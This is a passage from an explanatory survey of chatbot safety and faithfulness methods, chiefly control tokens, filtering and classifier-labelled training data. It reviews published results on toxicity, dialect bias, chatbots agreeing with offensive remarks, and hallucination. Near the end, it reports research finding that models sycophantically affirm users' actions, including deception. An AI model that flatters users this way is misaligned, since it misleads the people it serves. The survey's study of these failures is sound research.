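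However, a chatbot that changed the subject every time would get a nearly perfect score on this test, so the OK rates are meaningful only alongside the other two columns. The automatic classifier flagged only 0.9% of the fine-tuned baked-in model's replies to Reddit threads, but the model changed the subject in 66.1% of all those replies. With fewer safety examples in the training mix, it changed the subject in only 0.2% of replies, and the classifier flagged 7.5%.

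Xu and colleagues later added a test with 180 toxic Wikipedia comments that weren't meant to trick the chatbot. Plain BlenderBot gave acceptable replies to 67.8% of them, the two-stage models to about 98%, and the baked-in models to between 99.4% and 100%. Both methods therefore handled nearly all the obvious abuse, but their results still differed on subtler provocation. The researchers didn't test control tokens on these comments either.

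Baked-in safety has two advantages over a control token. Baked-in training adds a new kind of reply to the data, while a token mostly reweights what is already there. It also applies its classifier to the user's message, so the chatbot learns to respond differently when the message is offensive, whereas the Safe label depends only on the reply.

Data filtering, the other main method, is similar to using a control token. By definition, $P(y \mid x, \text{Safe})$ is the distribution of replies that the classifier labels safe. Filtering trains a model on only those replies, so an ideal model would behave the same way with either method. The measured results are also very similar. Xu and colleagues removed every Reddit example in which the classifier flagged the reply or its context, which left 70% of the data. A 400M model trained on the remaining data had 5.8% of its replies flagged, compared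 with 6.1% for the Safe token.

Removing all comments by authors who were often offensive was less effective. It discarded 70% of the data, and the classifier still flagged 11.1% of the model's replies. Many offensive comments come from people who are usually polite, so a filter based on authors misses them.

Xu and colleagues tested filtering only at the 400M size and only with automatic measures. They also expected it to work less well in hostile conversations, because a model that has never seen an offensive message won't have learned how to answer one and may copy it. In principle, a control token avoids this because the model still trains on the offensive messages, but no human evaluation tested whether that helps.

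### How labelling errors limit the token

Suppose 16% of training replies are truly unsafe. The classifier catches 60% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 160 are unsafe, and the classifier misses 64 of these. Of the 840 safe replies, it passes 798. The "Safe" examples therefore consist of 798 safe replies and 64 unsafe ones, and

$$\frac{64}{64+798} \approx 7.4\%$$

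of them are unsafe. A model that learned its token perfectly would still give an unsafe reply 7.4% of the time. The token would have cut the rate by about half, and better training on the same labels couldn't cut it further.

For an unsafe share $u$, recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{label Safe}) = \frac{u(1-r)}{u(1-r)+(1-u)(1-f)}.$$

The next table applies it to other invented rates. The last two rows use an unsafe share of 45%, BlenderBot's rate in the adversarial test.

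| Truly unsafe | Recall | False alarms | Unsafe among "Safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 60% | 5% | 7.4% |
| 16% | 60% | 0% | 7.1% |
| 16% | 80% | 5% | 3.9% |
| 45% | 60% | 5% | 25.6% |
| 45% | 20% | 5% | 40.8% |

The result depends heavily on how many unsafe replies the classifier misses and hardly at all on its false alarms. The same classifier also leaves a much higher floor in conversations where unsafe replies are common. If it misses most of the unsafe replies in those conversations, as in the last row, the token has almost no effect.

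Recall is probably lower in such conversations because the harm often depends on context. "That sounds like fun" is a friendly reply to someone who has been hiking and a bad one to someone who has just described hurting a stranger. A classifier that sees only the reply must give it the same label both times. Other researchers designed tokens specifically for the most common case, agreeing with an offensive remark.

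Xu and colleagues tested classifiers on adversarial conversations using F1 for the unsafe class, which combines the share of unsafe messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are unsafe. The standard classifier scored 61.0 out of 100. Training on adversarial conversations raised this to 78.3 for a version that saw only the message itself and 80.8 for one that also saw earlier messages. Most of the gain came from the adversarial examples, and only 2.5 points came from context.

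But these scores cover messages from both people and the chatbot, and people wrote about two thirds of the offensive ones. A human insult is usually recognisable without context, so context may help more in classifying the chatbot's replies, which are what a control token has to label. The study doesn't report separate scores for those replies.

The floor also depends on the model reproducing its labels exactly. A network might do better if it learns a broader idea of safety than the labels contain, or worse if it learns the labels poorly. Filtering has the same floor because it keeps the same 64 unsafe replies. A two-stage model also lets through whatever its classifier misses, but its developers can replace the classifier with a better one without retraining the chatbot.

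Even human labels are uncertain. On the adversarial data, annotators' agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues give extra weight to the person who prompted the reply. If that person thought at least half the population would find it unsafe, it counts as unsafe even if the other annotators disagree. Otherwise, at least half of the annotators have to mark it unsafe.

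### The same idea in GPT-2

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues tested a similar token on a general language model in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had the model continue the first half. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.5 counted as toxic.

They trained a small GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, each starting with a toxic or non-toxic token. At test time, they put the non-toxic token before the prompt. They compared this method with a ban on offensive words, further training on only the least toxic documents, and PPLM, which adjusts the model's activations as it generates text. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For the column without prompts, the model started with no text.

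| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Non-toxic token | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Banned words | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 5% | 17% | 49% |

The token had little effect, and with prompts it did slightly worse than a list of banned words. Its perplexity on web text was 18.91, compared with 18.04 for the original model, so it did little damage to the model. PPLM's result makes it look better than it is, because the researchers generated only 10 continuations per prompt with it, which gave it fewer chances to fail. They limited the number because each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

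Gehman and colleagues conclude that further training on non-toxic text works better than a control token. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the two methods also differed in how strictly their training examples were selected. By the detector's scores, only 2.1% of the documents in the web collection are toxic. If the researchers applied their usual threshold of 0.5, about 98% of the training documents had the non-toxic marker. When nothing else in the context suggests toxicity, even an ideal marker that common can raise the probability of a text by a factor of at most 1/0.979, or 1.02. Further training used only the cleanest 2% of documents, which had an average score of 0.02.

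Gehman and colleagues didn't try a marker reserved for that cleanest 2%. It might have worked much better, just as "calm" beat "Safe" on Reddit. Later papers, such as *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), used the original pair of markers for comparison.

### Dialect and the safety label

Safety classifiers also make more mistakes about some people's language than about others'. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets. The classifiers from all five sets tended to label tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English.

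*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews related evidence, including a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues. In that study, models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its writer identified as African American. The human labels were part of the problem. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

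Toxicity ratings also vary with the annotators' own views. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) collected 173 people's toxicity ratings of about 600 posts, along with information about their identities and beliefs. According to the 2026 review, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

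Perspective API shows the same pattern. Gehman and colleagues used a word-based detector to estimate how likely each of their texts was to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated with the toxicity score at 0.16 for prompts and 0.21 for the human-written continuations. Both correlations are weak and don't by themselves separate false alarms from toxic text.

The effect of such errors depends on how a chatbot uses the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies in Standard American English and 10% in African American English. An ideal Safe token scales the probability of a harmless reply in proportion to its chance of passing the classifier, so replies in African American English would become about 5% less likely relative to the others (0.90/0.95 = 0.947). In a two-stage model with the same error rates for users' messages, the chatbot would change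 the subject twice as often after harmless messages in African American English. Baked-in safety would teach the chatbot to react to the dialect in the same way.

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, reduced the problem by training a classifier to detect toxicity while discouraging it from relying on signs of dialect. False alarms on African American English fell substantially, with little loss of overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite Sap's findings and acknowledge that all their annotators were English speakers in the United States. They ask others to investigate whether classifiers trained on their data are biased against particular groups, but report no measurements of such bias.

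## Tokens against agreeing with offensive remarks

If a user calls a group of people stupid and the chatbot answers "I know, right?", the reply contains no offensive word but still endorses the insult. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, call such replies contextually offensive. They measured how often people and chatbots agree with offensive remarks, then trained chatbots with control tokens meant to prevent such agreement.

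A list of banned words misses most offensive replies. Annotators found 179 offensive replies among 2,000 from DialoGPT, and only about 6 contained anything from a list of 378 offensive words and phrases. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model with 175 billion parameters, gave 389 offensive replies, of which about 154 contained a listed term. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which removed most profanity but left many politely worded insults. Most of the offensive replies were insults in their own right, and a smaller share were offensive only because they agreed with an offensive remark.

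### How often people and chatbots agree

These figures come from ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019, each extended with one reply from DialoGPT and one from GPT-3. Offensive comments are rare in a random sample, so the researchers drew half of the threads from those whose last comment a classifier had flagged. Five crowdworkers marked every comment in each thread as offensive or safe, and marked its stance towards each earlier comment as agree, disagree or neutral. Two of the five votes were enough for a label of "offensive" or "agree".

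People agreed in 41.6% of their replies to offensive comments and 12.9% of their replies to safe ones. The sampling probably inflates the first figure. Annotators judged 90.7% of the replies agreeing with an offensive comment to be also offensive, so threads ending in such a reply were more likely to enter the collection. But agreement was also about three times as common after offensive comments when the researchers ran their classifiers on 5 million threads.

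Baheti and colleagues suspect that Reddit users rarely respond to an offensive comment unless they share its view. The training data contain those responses but no record of the people who disliked the comment and didn't reply. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

### Training the tokens

The researchers fine-tuned DialoGPT with three sets of tokens. One set marks the reply as offensive or safe, another marks its stance towards the previous comment as agreeing or neutral, and the third marks both. The token goes directly before the reply, and at test time the developer sets it to "safe", "neutral" or both.

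The researchers used two classifiers trained on ToxiChat to label the 5 million threads. They kept only labels above confidence thresholds chosen so that at least 75% would be correct. This left about 250,000 examples for each set of tokens, and the final sample included about 100,000 offensive replies and 75,000 agreeing ones.

Only about 10,000 replies, or one for every 500 threads, passed the threshold for "disagree", and the researchers discarded them. A developer could therefore steer the model away from agreeing, but not toward disagreeing. That many examples might have been enough for a simpler attribute, since the rarest bin of gendered words in LIGHT had roughly half as many.

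The stance examples also came only from threads in which every comment was safe, so the model learned what neutral replies look like in harmless conversations. It then had to produce them after insults.

### Tokens compared with further training

The alternative method, domain-adaptive pretraining, continues training the chatbot only on examples with the desired label. In earlier GPT-2 experiments by Gehman and colleagues, it reduced toxicity more than a control token did.

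Baheti and colleagues tested both methods on 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The table gives the percentage of replies that their classifiers put in each category. "Listed words" is the percentage containing an entry from the list of offensive terms.

| Model | Offensive | Agree | Neutral | Listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 29.6 | 13.8 | 79.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-3 | 41.0 | 18.6 | 70.2 | 26.6 |
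| BlenderBot | 19.6 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 7.8 |
| Further training, safe | 16.0 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 4.0 |
| Further training, safe and neutral | 18.2 | 9.0 | 86.4 | 4.0 |
| Token, safe | 29.6 | 22.4 | 72.2 | 9.4 |
| Token, neutral | 17.4 | 15.0 | 80.8 | 4.2 |
| Tokens, safe and neutral | 20.6 | 11.4 | 85.4 | 8.2 |

The safe token did not change the rate of offensive replies, while further training on safe replies nearly halved it. An ideal model would do equally well with either method. This comparison is fairer than the one on GPT-2 because both methods used the same confidence threshold to classify replies as safe.

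This is probably because the token model also trained on the offensive replies. DialoGPT had seen few offensive phrases before, and the new examples seem to have taught it some that the safe token didn't fully suppress. The share of replies with listed words rose from 5.6% to 9.4%. With the neutral token, whose examples came only from safe threads, this share was slightly below the original model's, and far fewer replies were offensive.

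Training only for safe language also made agreement with offensive remarks more common. The rate rose from 13.8% to 18.4% with further training and to 22.4% with the safe token. It was higher still for BlenderBot, which had learned from friendly crowdsourced chat. People in friendly conversations often agree with each other, so a chatbot that imitates them will often agree with insults too.

Two annotators then judged replies to 250 of these threads, with a third resolving disagreements. They left out GPT-3, which the researchers couldn't fine-tune.

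| Model | Plausible | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| BlenderBot | 91.2% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% |
| Further training, safe and neutral | 77.2% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% |
| Tokens, safe and neutral | 84.0% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 22.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the best model showed 19% less agreement and gave 29% fewer offensive replies than the baseline. Those reductions came from further training, which lowered agreement from 21.2% to 17.2% and offensive replies from 26.0% to 18.4%. With the tokens, agreement rose by one reply out of 250, and offensive replies fell by 8, or about 12%.

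Even the main results are based on few replies. Further training reduced the number of agreeing replies from 53 to 43, only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. It reduced the number of offensive replies from 65 to 46, about two standard errors.

BlenderBot was the least offensive of the four but agreed with offensive comments most often. Annotators judged at least 12.4% of its replies to be in agreement with an offensive comment but not offensive themselves. For example, after an abusive rant about a basketball player, BlenderBot said it didn't like him either and that he "flops a lot". The annotators marked this as agreement but not as offensive. A low agreement rate is therefore an imperfect measure of safety, since a chatbot can agree with someone's complaint without endorsing the abuse that came with it.

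### How reliable the stance labels were

The stance classifier's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the three stances, was 0.53. This average hides a large difference between common and rare stances:

$$\frac{0.35 + 0.32 + 0.92}{3} = 0.53.$$

The scores are for agree, disagree and neutral, in that order. The classifier was good at recognising neutral replies, which are by far the most common, and poor at recognising the other two. The offensiveness classifier had an F1 of 0.71 overall but only 0.49 on DialoGPT's replies.

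People also found stance difficult to label. Any two crowdworkers gave the same stance label 85.1% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.22. The second figure is much lower because most labels are "neutral", so two people who chose it nearly every time would usually match. Chance-corrected agreement on offensiveness was 0.42. Combining the five votes helped, and the combined stance labels for 40 threads had an F1 of 0.94 when compared with those of a careful in-house annotator.

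Keeping only confident labels removes many errors, but it probably also favours blunt agreement, such as "exactly" or "so true", over sarcastic or implied agreement. The chatbot may then learn to avoid only the blunt kind. Consistent with this, human judges found 1.5 times as much agreement as the classifier did in DialoGPT's replies, and 1.9 times as much in those of the two fine-tuned models. The judges' figure for the pair of tokens was 21.6%, although the classifier's score of 11.4% had suggested an improvement.

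### Whether a neutral reply is the right goal

Neutral replies include thoughtful questions and remarks unrelated to the conversation. After two users insulted a man named Blake, the model with both tokens asked about eating at Gracie's that night. The model with further training wrote "A true epic underdog story." The annotators marked both replies as plausible, neutral and inoffensive, so both counted as successes.

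Baheti and colleagues treat neutrality as a first step. They prefer it to shutting down the conversation, because safety classifiers raise many false alarms, but they hope that future chatbots will respond with counter-speech, which challenges an offensive remark without being toxic. The chatbot's response can affect whether the user offends again. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) measured a re-offence ratio of 92% with the avoidance strategy that commercial chatbots used and 43% with the best alternative.

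A fixed neutral token also discourages the chatbot from agreeing with harmless remarks. Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, tried to make the chatbot's stance depend on the user's message. They left DialoGPT's weights unchanged and used ToxiChat to train prefixes, which are short vectors that serve the same purpose as a token.

The first test used one prefix for acceptable replies and another for replies that were offensive or supported an offensive remark. With the "acceptable" prefix, the average support score for offensive remarks, as measured by an outside stance classifier, rose from 0.253 to 0.324. A simple label wasn't enough to teach the model how a reply related to the message, as with relatedness in See and colleagues' experiments.

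The network first takes the user's message and an initial prefix, and produces a second prefix for that message. The second prefix, combined with one for inoffensive language, then guides the reply. During training, one extra loss term pushes the network to produce different prefixes for acceptable and unacceptable replies to an offensive message. Another pushes it to distinguish between offensive and harmless messages.

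Support for offensive remarks fell to 0.225, while support for harmless ones stayed at 0.262, the same as for plain DialoGPT. The improvement is small, and there was no human evaluation. The replies were also less natural as measured by a larger GPT-2, with a perplexity of 157 compared with 110 for the original model.

Neutrality has since become a common response to contested opinions. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) asked three commercial models from 2024 for their stance on 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral on 328 and GPT-4o mini on 251. Gemini 1.5 Flash was neutral on only 95 and disagreed with 219. Agreement was much more common in Arabic than in English, rising from 11 opinions to 73 for Claude, 63 to 160 for GPT and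 39 to 126 for Gemini. The prompt attributed each opinion to a friend and listed "neutral" as an option, so these models may be less neutral in ordinary conversation.

Models still agree too readily when people ask about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. Participants in its experiments also rated the flattering responses as better, so training a model on such ratings could make it agree more.

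### Writing better example replies

A token can't make a model produce good objections or apologies if the training data contain hardly any. One solution is to pay people to write them. For *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) started with excerpts from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data that ended in an unsafe message. One crowdworker objected to the message, and another wrote a polite reply accepting the criticism. The dataset has 7,881 conversations.

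Before training on these examples, BlenderBot apologised in 19.2% of its replies to such criticism and often defended what it had said. Afterwards it apologised in about 90%. Judges preferred the new model's replies for civility by 83% to 17%, and the model was no less engaging in ordinary chat.

The training mix also included ordinary conversations from Blended Skill Talk, to stop the model from apologising constantly. The researchers removed the personas from these, because the conversations about unsafe messages had none. When they left the personas in, 25% of the model's replies in general conversation contained "sorry", and only 40% of those made sense. The model had apparently learned to apologise when the persona was missing, so the persona worked as an accidental control token.

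Even the final model relied on a few stock apologies, and its five most common replies made up 85% of its responses to criticism. It also apologised when a user called the historical denial of women's right to vote sexist, as though the user had criticised it. Apologising does not change the model, so it would make the same offensive remark again.

SaFeRDialogues covers a chatbot's own offensive remarks. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) addresses offensive remarks by users, with 58,137 conversations in which GPT-3 drafted the problematic messages and crowdworkers wrote constructive responses. The instructions favoured asking questions first, showing empathy and suggesting a better course of action. The workers based each response on a rule of thumb, such as "You should look out for others."

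The researchers trained a chatbot called Prost on these conversations, using the same Reddit model that BlenderBot had started from. One version writes only a reply, while the other writes a rule of thumb first and then a reply based on it. They tested both on offensive comments from ToxiChat, using the same kinds of automatic measures as Baheti and colleagues:

| Model | Disagree | Agree | Offensive |
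|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 6.6% | 13.8% | 29.6% |
| BlenderBot | 14.0% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Prost, rule and reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

BlenderBot 2 and Instruct GPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, rarely agreed with the offensive comments or objected to them. At least 90% of their replies were neutral, and Kim and colleagues warn that neutral replies can come across as condoning the remark.

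With better examples alone, Prost didn't object much more often than BlenderBot, but it objected far more often when it also wrote a rule first. Classifiers also flagged more of that version's replies as offensive, perhaps because an objection often repeats the insult it rejects and classifiers handle negation poorly. The stance figures should be read with similar caution because stance classifiers are bad at recognising disagreement.

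The crowdworkers were almost all from the United States, and most were white and liberal-leaning, so their rules won't suit every user. Kim and colleagues also warn that a chatbot trained only on these conversations could become too negative, and they trained Prost on six ordinary chat datasets as well.

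## Tokens for staying faithful to a source text

SaFeRDialogues and ProsocialDialog paid people to write the kinds of reply that chatbots lacked. To avoid that expense, *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) kept an existing set of flawed human replies and used several control tokens at once to mark how closely each reply stuck to its source.

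Their chatbot, built at Google Research, receives a passage of evidence along with the conversation. It should share only what the passage states or implies, in words that suit the conversation. Anything else counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The researchers supplied the right passage each time, whereas a real system would also have to find it.

The training data came from Wizard of Wikipedia, where one speaker (the "wizard") chooses a sentence or two from the encyclopaedia to support each reply. The people playing the wizard often went beyond this evidence. In one conversation, the evidence is only that the San Antonio Spurs are a basketball team, but the wizard reminisces about watching them from box seats with a fajita buffet. Of the 73,571 training replies, 44% are in the first person, and only 23% follow from the evidence, according to an automatic classifier.

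### Three labels for each reply

The objective-voice token records whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun from a word list, such as "I" or "my". It is meant to flag opinions and anecdotes.

The lexical-precision token depends on the share of a reply's words that also occur in the evidence. Rashkin and colleagues split the training replies into three equal groups by this share and gave each group a token for high, medium or low precision.

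The entailment token comes from a language-inference model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. The researchers used RoBERTa, a pre-trained Transformer, and gave the same "non-entailed" token to replies that contradict the evidence and to replies that go beyond it.

In an invented example, the evidence is "The lighthouse was built in 1854 and stands 31 metres tall," and the wizard replies, "I love lighthouses! This one was built in 1854." Four of the reply's nine words ("was", "built", "in" and "1854") are in the evidence, so its lexical precision is 4/9, or 0.44. The average training reply scores 0.43, so this one probably gets the token for medium precision. It also gets the first-person token and, because nothing in the passage supports "I love lighthouses", the non-entailed token. The table compares it with three other possible replies, using the labels an accurate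 classifier would assign.

| Reply | First person | Lexical precision | Entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love lighthouses! This one was built in 1854." | Yes | 4/9 = 0.44 | No |
| "It was built in 1854." | No | 4/5 = 0.80 | Yes |
| "The lighthouse was not built in 1854." | No | 6/7 = 0.86 | No |
| "It dates from the mid-nineteenth century." | No | 1/6 = 0.17 | Yes |

The third reply scores highest on word overlap but is false, so overlap alone isn't enough to ensure faithfulness. The last reply is a faithful paraphrase with almost no overlap, so a chatbot set to high precision will tend to avoid replies like it.

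The three tokens go in front of the evidence and the conversation. At test time, the developer always sets them to no first person, high precision and entailed. About 12,000 of the training replies, or 16%, have that combination. If the context gave no hint of the labels, then by Bayes' rule the three tokens together could make a reply with that combination about six times as likely.

### What each token changed

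Rashkin and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained Transformers, GPT-2 and T5, and first tested the tokens one at a time. The table gives T5's results on held-out conversations.

| Tokens used | No first person | Lexical precision | Entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 63.9% | 44.4% |
| Objective voice | 99.4% | 70.7% | 65.1% |
| Lexical precision | 63.3% | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Entailment | 80.3% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
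| All three | 99.9% | 84.2% | 89.4% |

Each token improved all three measures, because the labels overlap in the data. An anecdote usually contains "I", uses words that aren't in the evidence, and doesn't follow from it. The entailment token raised lexical precision slightly more than the lexical-precision token did, and the same happened with GPT-2. Still, using all three tokens together worked better than using any one alone.

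These measures also supplied the labels, so the models with tokens have an advantage on them. Rashkin and colleagues therefore put more weight on human ratings.

### Tokens compared with selection

They also tried resampling, in which the chatbot writes a reply at random from its likely wordings and a program checks it for first-person pronouns, precision and entailment. If the reply fails any check, the chatbot tries again, up to ten times. This method needs no retraining and works with or without control tokens.

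The next table gives T5's results on test conversations about topics that also occur in the training data. Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5, with 100 replies per model. The last row gives results for a T5 trained only on the 12,000 replies that pass all three checks, with no tokens or selection.

| T5 model | No first person | Lexical precision | Entailed | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
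|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51.1% | 64.0% | 45.1% | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Tokens | 99.7% | 84.3% | 89.0% | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Selection | 77.5% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Tokens and selection | 99.8% | 85.0% | 94.0% | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |
| Filtered data | 99.6% | 85.6% | 91.9% | – | – | – |

The tokens alone raised faithfulness by almost one point, about twice the gain from selection alone, and objectivity by 1.7 points, about 1.7 times the gain from selection alone. Adding selection to the tokens raised the entailment rate by another five points, but human raters found the replies less faithful than with tokens only (4.42 against 4.64, a statistically significant difference). The selection program uses the same classifier that produced the entailment score, so some of those five points may come from replies that score better on the classifier without being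 more faithful. Adding selection also restored most of the relevance lost with the tokens.

With GPT-2, the two methods' results were closer. The entailment rate rose from 34.2% to 73.8% with tokens, to 71.4% with selection and to 93.9% with both, but nobody rated these replies.

Selection alone often found no acceptable reply. If every sample had even a one-in-four chance of passing, all ten would fail only 5.6% of the time ($0.75^{10}$). Yet 25.3% of the final T5 replies were still not entailed, so in many conversations nearly every sample must have failed. Tokens help here because they change which replies the model is likely to write.

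Training on a filtered sixth of the data gave slightly better precision and entailment than using control tokens, even though Rashkin and colleagues had argued that filtering would discard too much data. They report in their appendix that the controlled model scores up to two points higher on entailment, but this is true only of the version that also uses selection. Filtering had also nearly matched the Safe token on Reddit. The tokens' remaining advantage is that a developer can switch the same model back to chattier replies.

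### The price in conversation

The tokens didn't reduce fluency, and every T5 model scored 4.99 or 5.00. Relevance fell from 4.84 to 4.66 with the tokens, a small but significant drop. The labels don't depend on whether a reply is relevant. Among the rated replies, lexical precision correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.83) but not with relevance (0.05).

The printed examples illustrate this. When a user says that a poor sense of balance makes even cycling hard, GPT-2 with tokens repeats its source passage about unicycles on mountain trails. When asked whether George Foreman invented the George Foreman grill, it answers that he did and then names the real inventor. When asked whether it has ever been snowboarding, it answers "yes, it's popular in the united states". The "yes" claims a personal experience without a first-person pronoun. But according to the source passage, snowboarding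 has been in decline there since 2007.

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) found a larger downside in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. They had two linguists judge 200 replies per model on Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar datasets. They called a reply uncooperative if the evidence supported it but it didn't fit the conversation. The table leaves out the remaining replies, which were too generic to contain any information.

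| Dataset | Replies from | Partly or wholly unsupported | Supported, cooperative | Supported, uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | People | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| | GPT-2 | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| | GPT-2 with tokens | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |
| CMU-DoG | People | 66.5% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| | GPT-2 | 81.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| | GPT-2 with tokens | 67.0% | 13.5% | 17.0% |
| TopicalChat | People | 63.9% | 22.9% | 0.5% |
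| | GPT-2 | 79.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| | GPT-2 with tokens | 65.2% | 12.1% | 20.7% |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the tokens cut unsupported replies by more than half. But most of the replies that replaced them were uncooperative, and most of those copied much or all of the evidence. The share of replies that were both supported and cooperative rose by only eight percentage points and stayed below the share among human replies.

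The labels themselves can encourage copying. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), annotators judged about 12,000 replies from four models. T5 with control tokens did best, but 30.8% of its replies still contained unsupported information, compared with 70% across all four models. The researchers then tested automatic measures of support against these judgements. On every word-overlap and similarity measure, unsupported replies that copied long phrases scored higher on average than supported paraphrases. Language-inference classifiers also tended to miss unsupported replies that copied a lot. If the system that labels the training data makes the same mistakes, the chatbot learns that copying is the safest way to satisfy the "high precision" and "entailed" tokens.

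Training on better replies avoided this trade-off. For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers edited about 21,000 wizard replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, removing unsupported claims and paraphrasing the evidence instead of copying it. Human judges then rated 200 replies from each T5 model, scoring the faithful ones from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness and engagingness.

| Training data | Tokens | Hallucination | Cooperativeness | Engagingness |
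|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Original | Yes | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| Edited | No | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| Edited | Yes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |

Editing the data reduced hallucination almost three times as much as the tokens did and made the replies more cooperative. With the edited data, the tokens prevented only about five more hallucinations in 200 replies, a difference well within chance, and still lowered cooperativeness by a full point.

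### Why these tokens worked when relatedness failed

A relatedness token had almost no effect on how closely the replies of See and colleagues' chatbot related to the partner's last remark. The precision and entailment tokens had a large effect, even though they also describe a relation between the reply and another text.

GPT-2 and T5 were stronger starting models than See and colleagues' small LSTM. But using a pre-trained Transformer doesn't guarantee that control tokens will work, since DialoGPT is also a pre-trained Transformer and learned little from its stance tokens.

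The labels may also have been clearer, because shared words and entailment are more definite than cosine similarity, the basis of the relatedness label. Cosine similarity can be high for two otherwise unrelated sentences about coffee. DialoGPT's stance labels were also unreliable.

A third possibility is that the task is easier. A model has to come up with related words itself, but it can follow a faithfulness token in any conversation by copying from the passage it is given. The uncooperative replies suggest that the models learned to do this. The tokens also helped less on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, whose passages average more than 200 words, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia. Longer passages are harder to copy whole, but they also make the automatic labels less reliable.

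None of these experiments separates the three explanations. That would require, for example, training an LSTM with entailment labels, or GPT-2 with the old relatedness label. Part of the success comes from the objective-voice token, which on its own raised T5's entailment rate by 21 points. That token only has to suppress a few pronouns, not control a relation between the response and another text.

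### Later use of the tokens

Researchers kept using the tokens as a baseline and sometimes as part of other methods. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) used the precision and entailment tokens with Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Three expert annotators found that the evidence fully supported 85.5% of the model's replies on Wizard of Wikipedia with the tokens and 72.3% without. On DSTC9, a set of customer-service conversations, the figures were 94.7% and 89.7%. Replies with the tokens were slightly less cooperative and paraphrased less on both datasets.

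Daheim and colleagues then combined the tokens with their own method. They trained a copy of the chatbot to hallucinate and subtracted the resulting weight changes from the original's weights, making larger changes to the weights that mattered most for hallucination. With this combination, the supported share reached 96.8% on Wizard of Wikipedia and 98.0% on DSTC9, but cooperativeness and paraphrasing fell further.

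Researchers also continued to use the idea outside dialogue. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) follows earlier work by Katja Filippova and uses tokens for low, medium and high hallucination in a model that turns database-like facts into prose. These were all research systems, and none of the papers reports using the tokens in a public chatbot.

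## What chatbots used in place of control tokens

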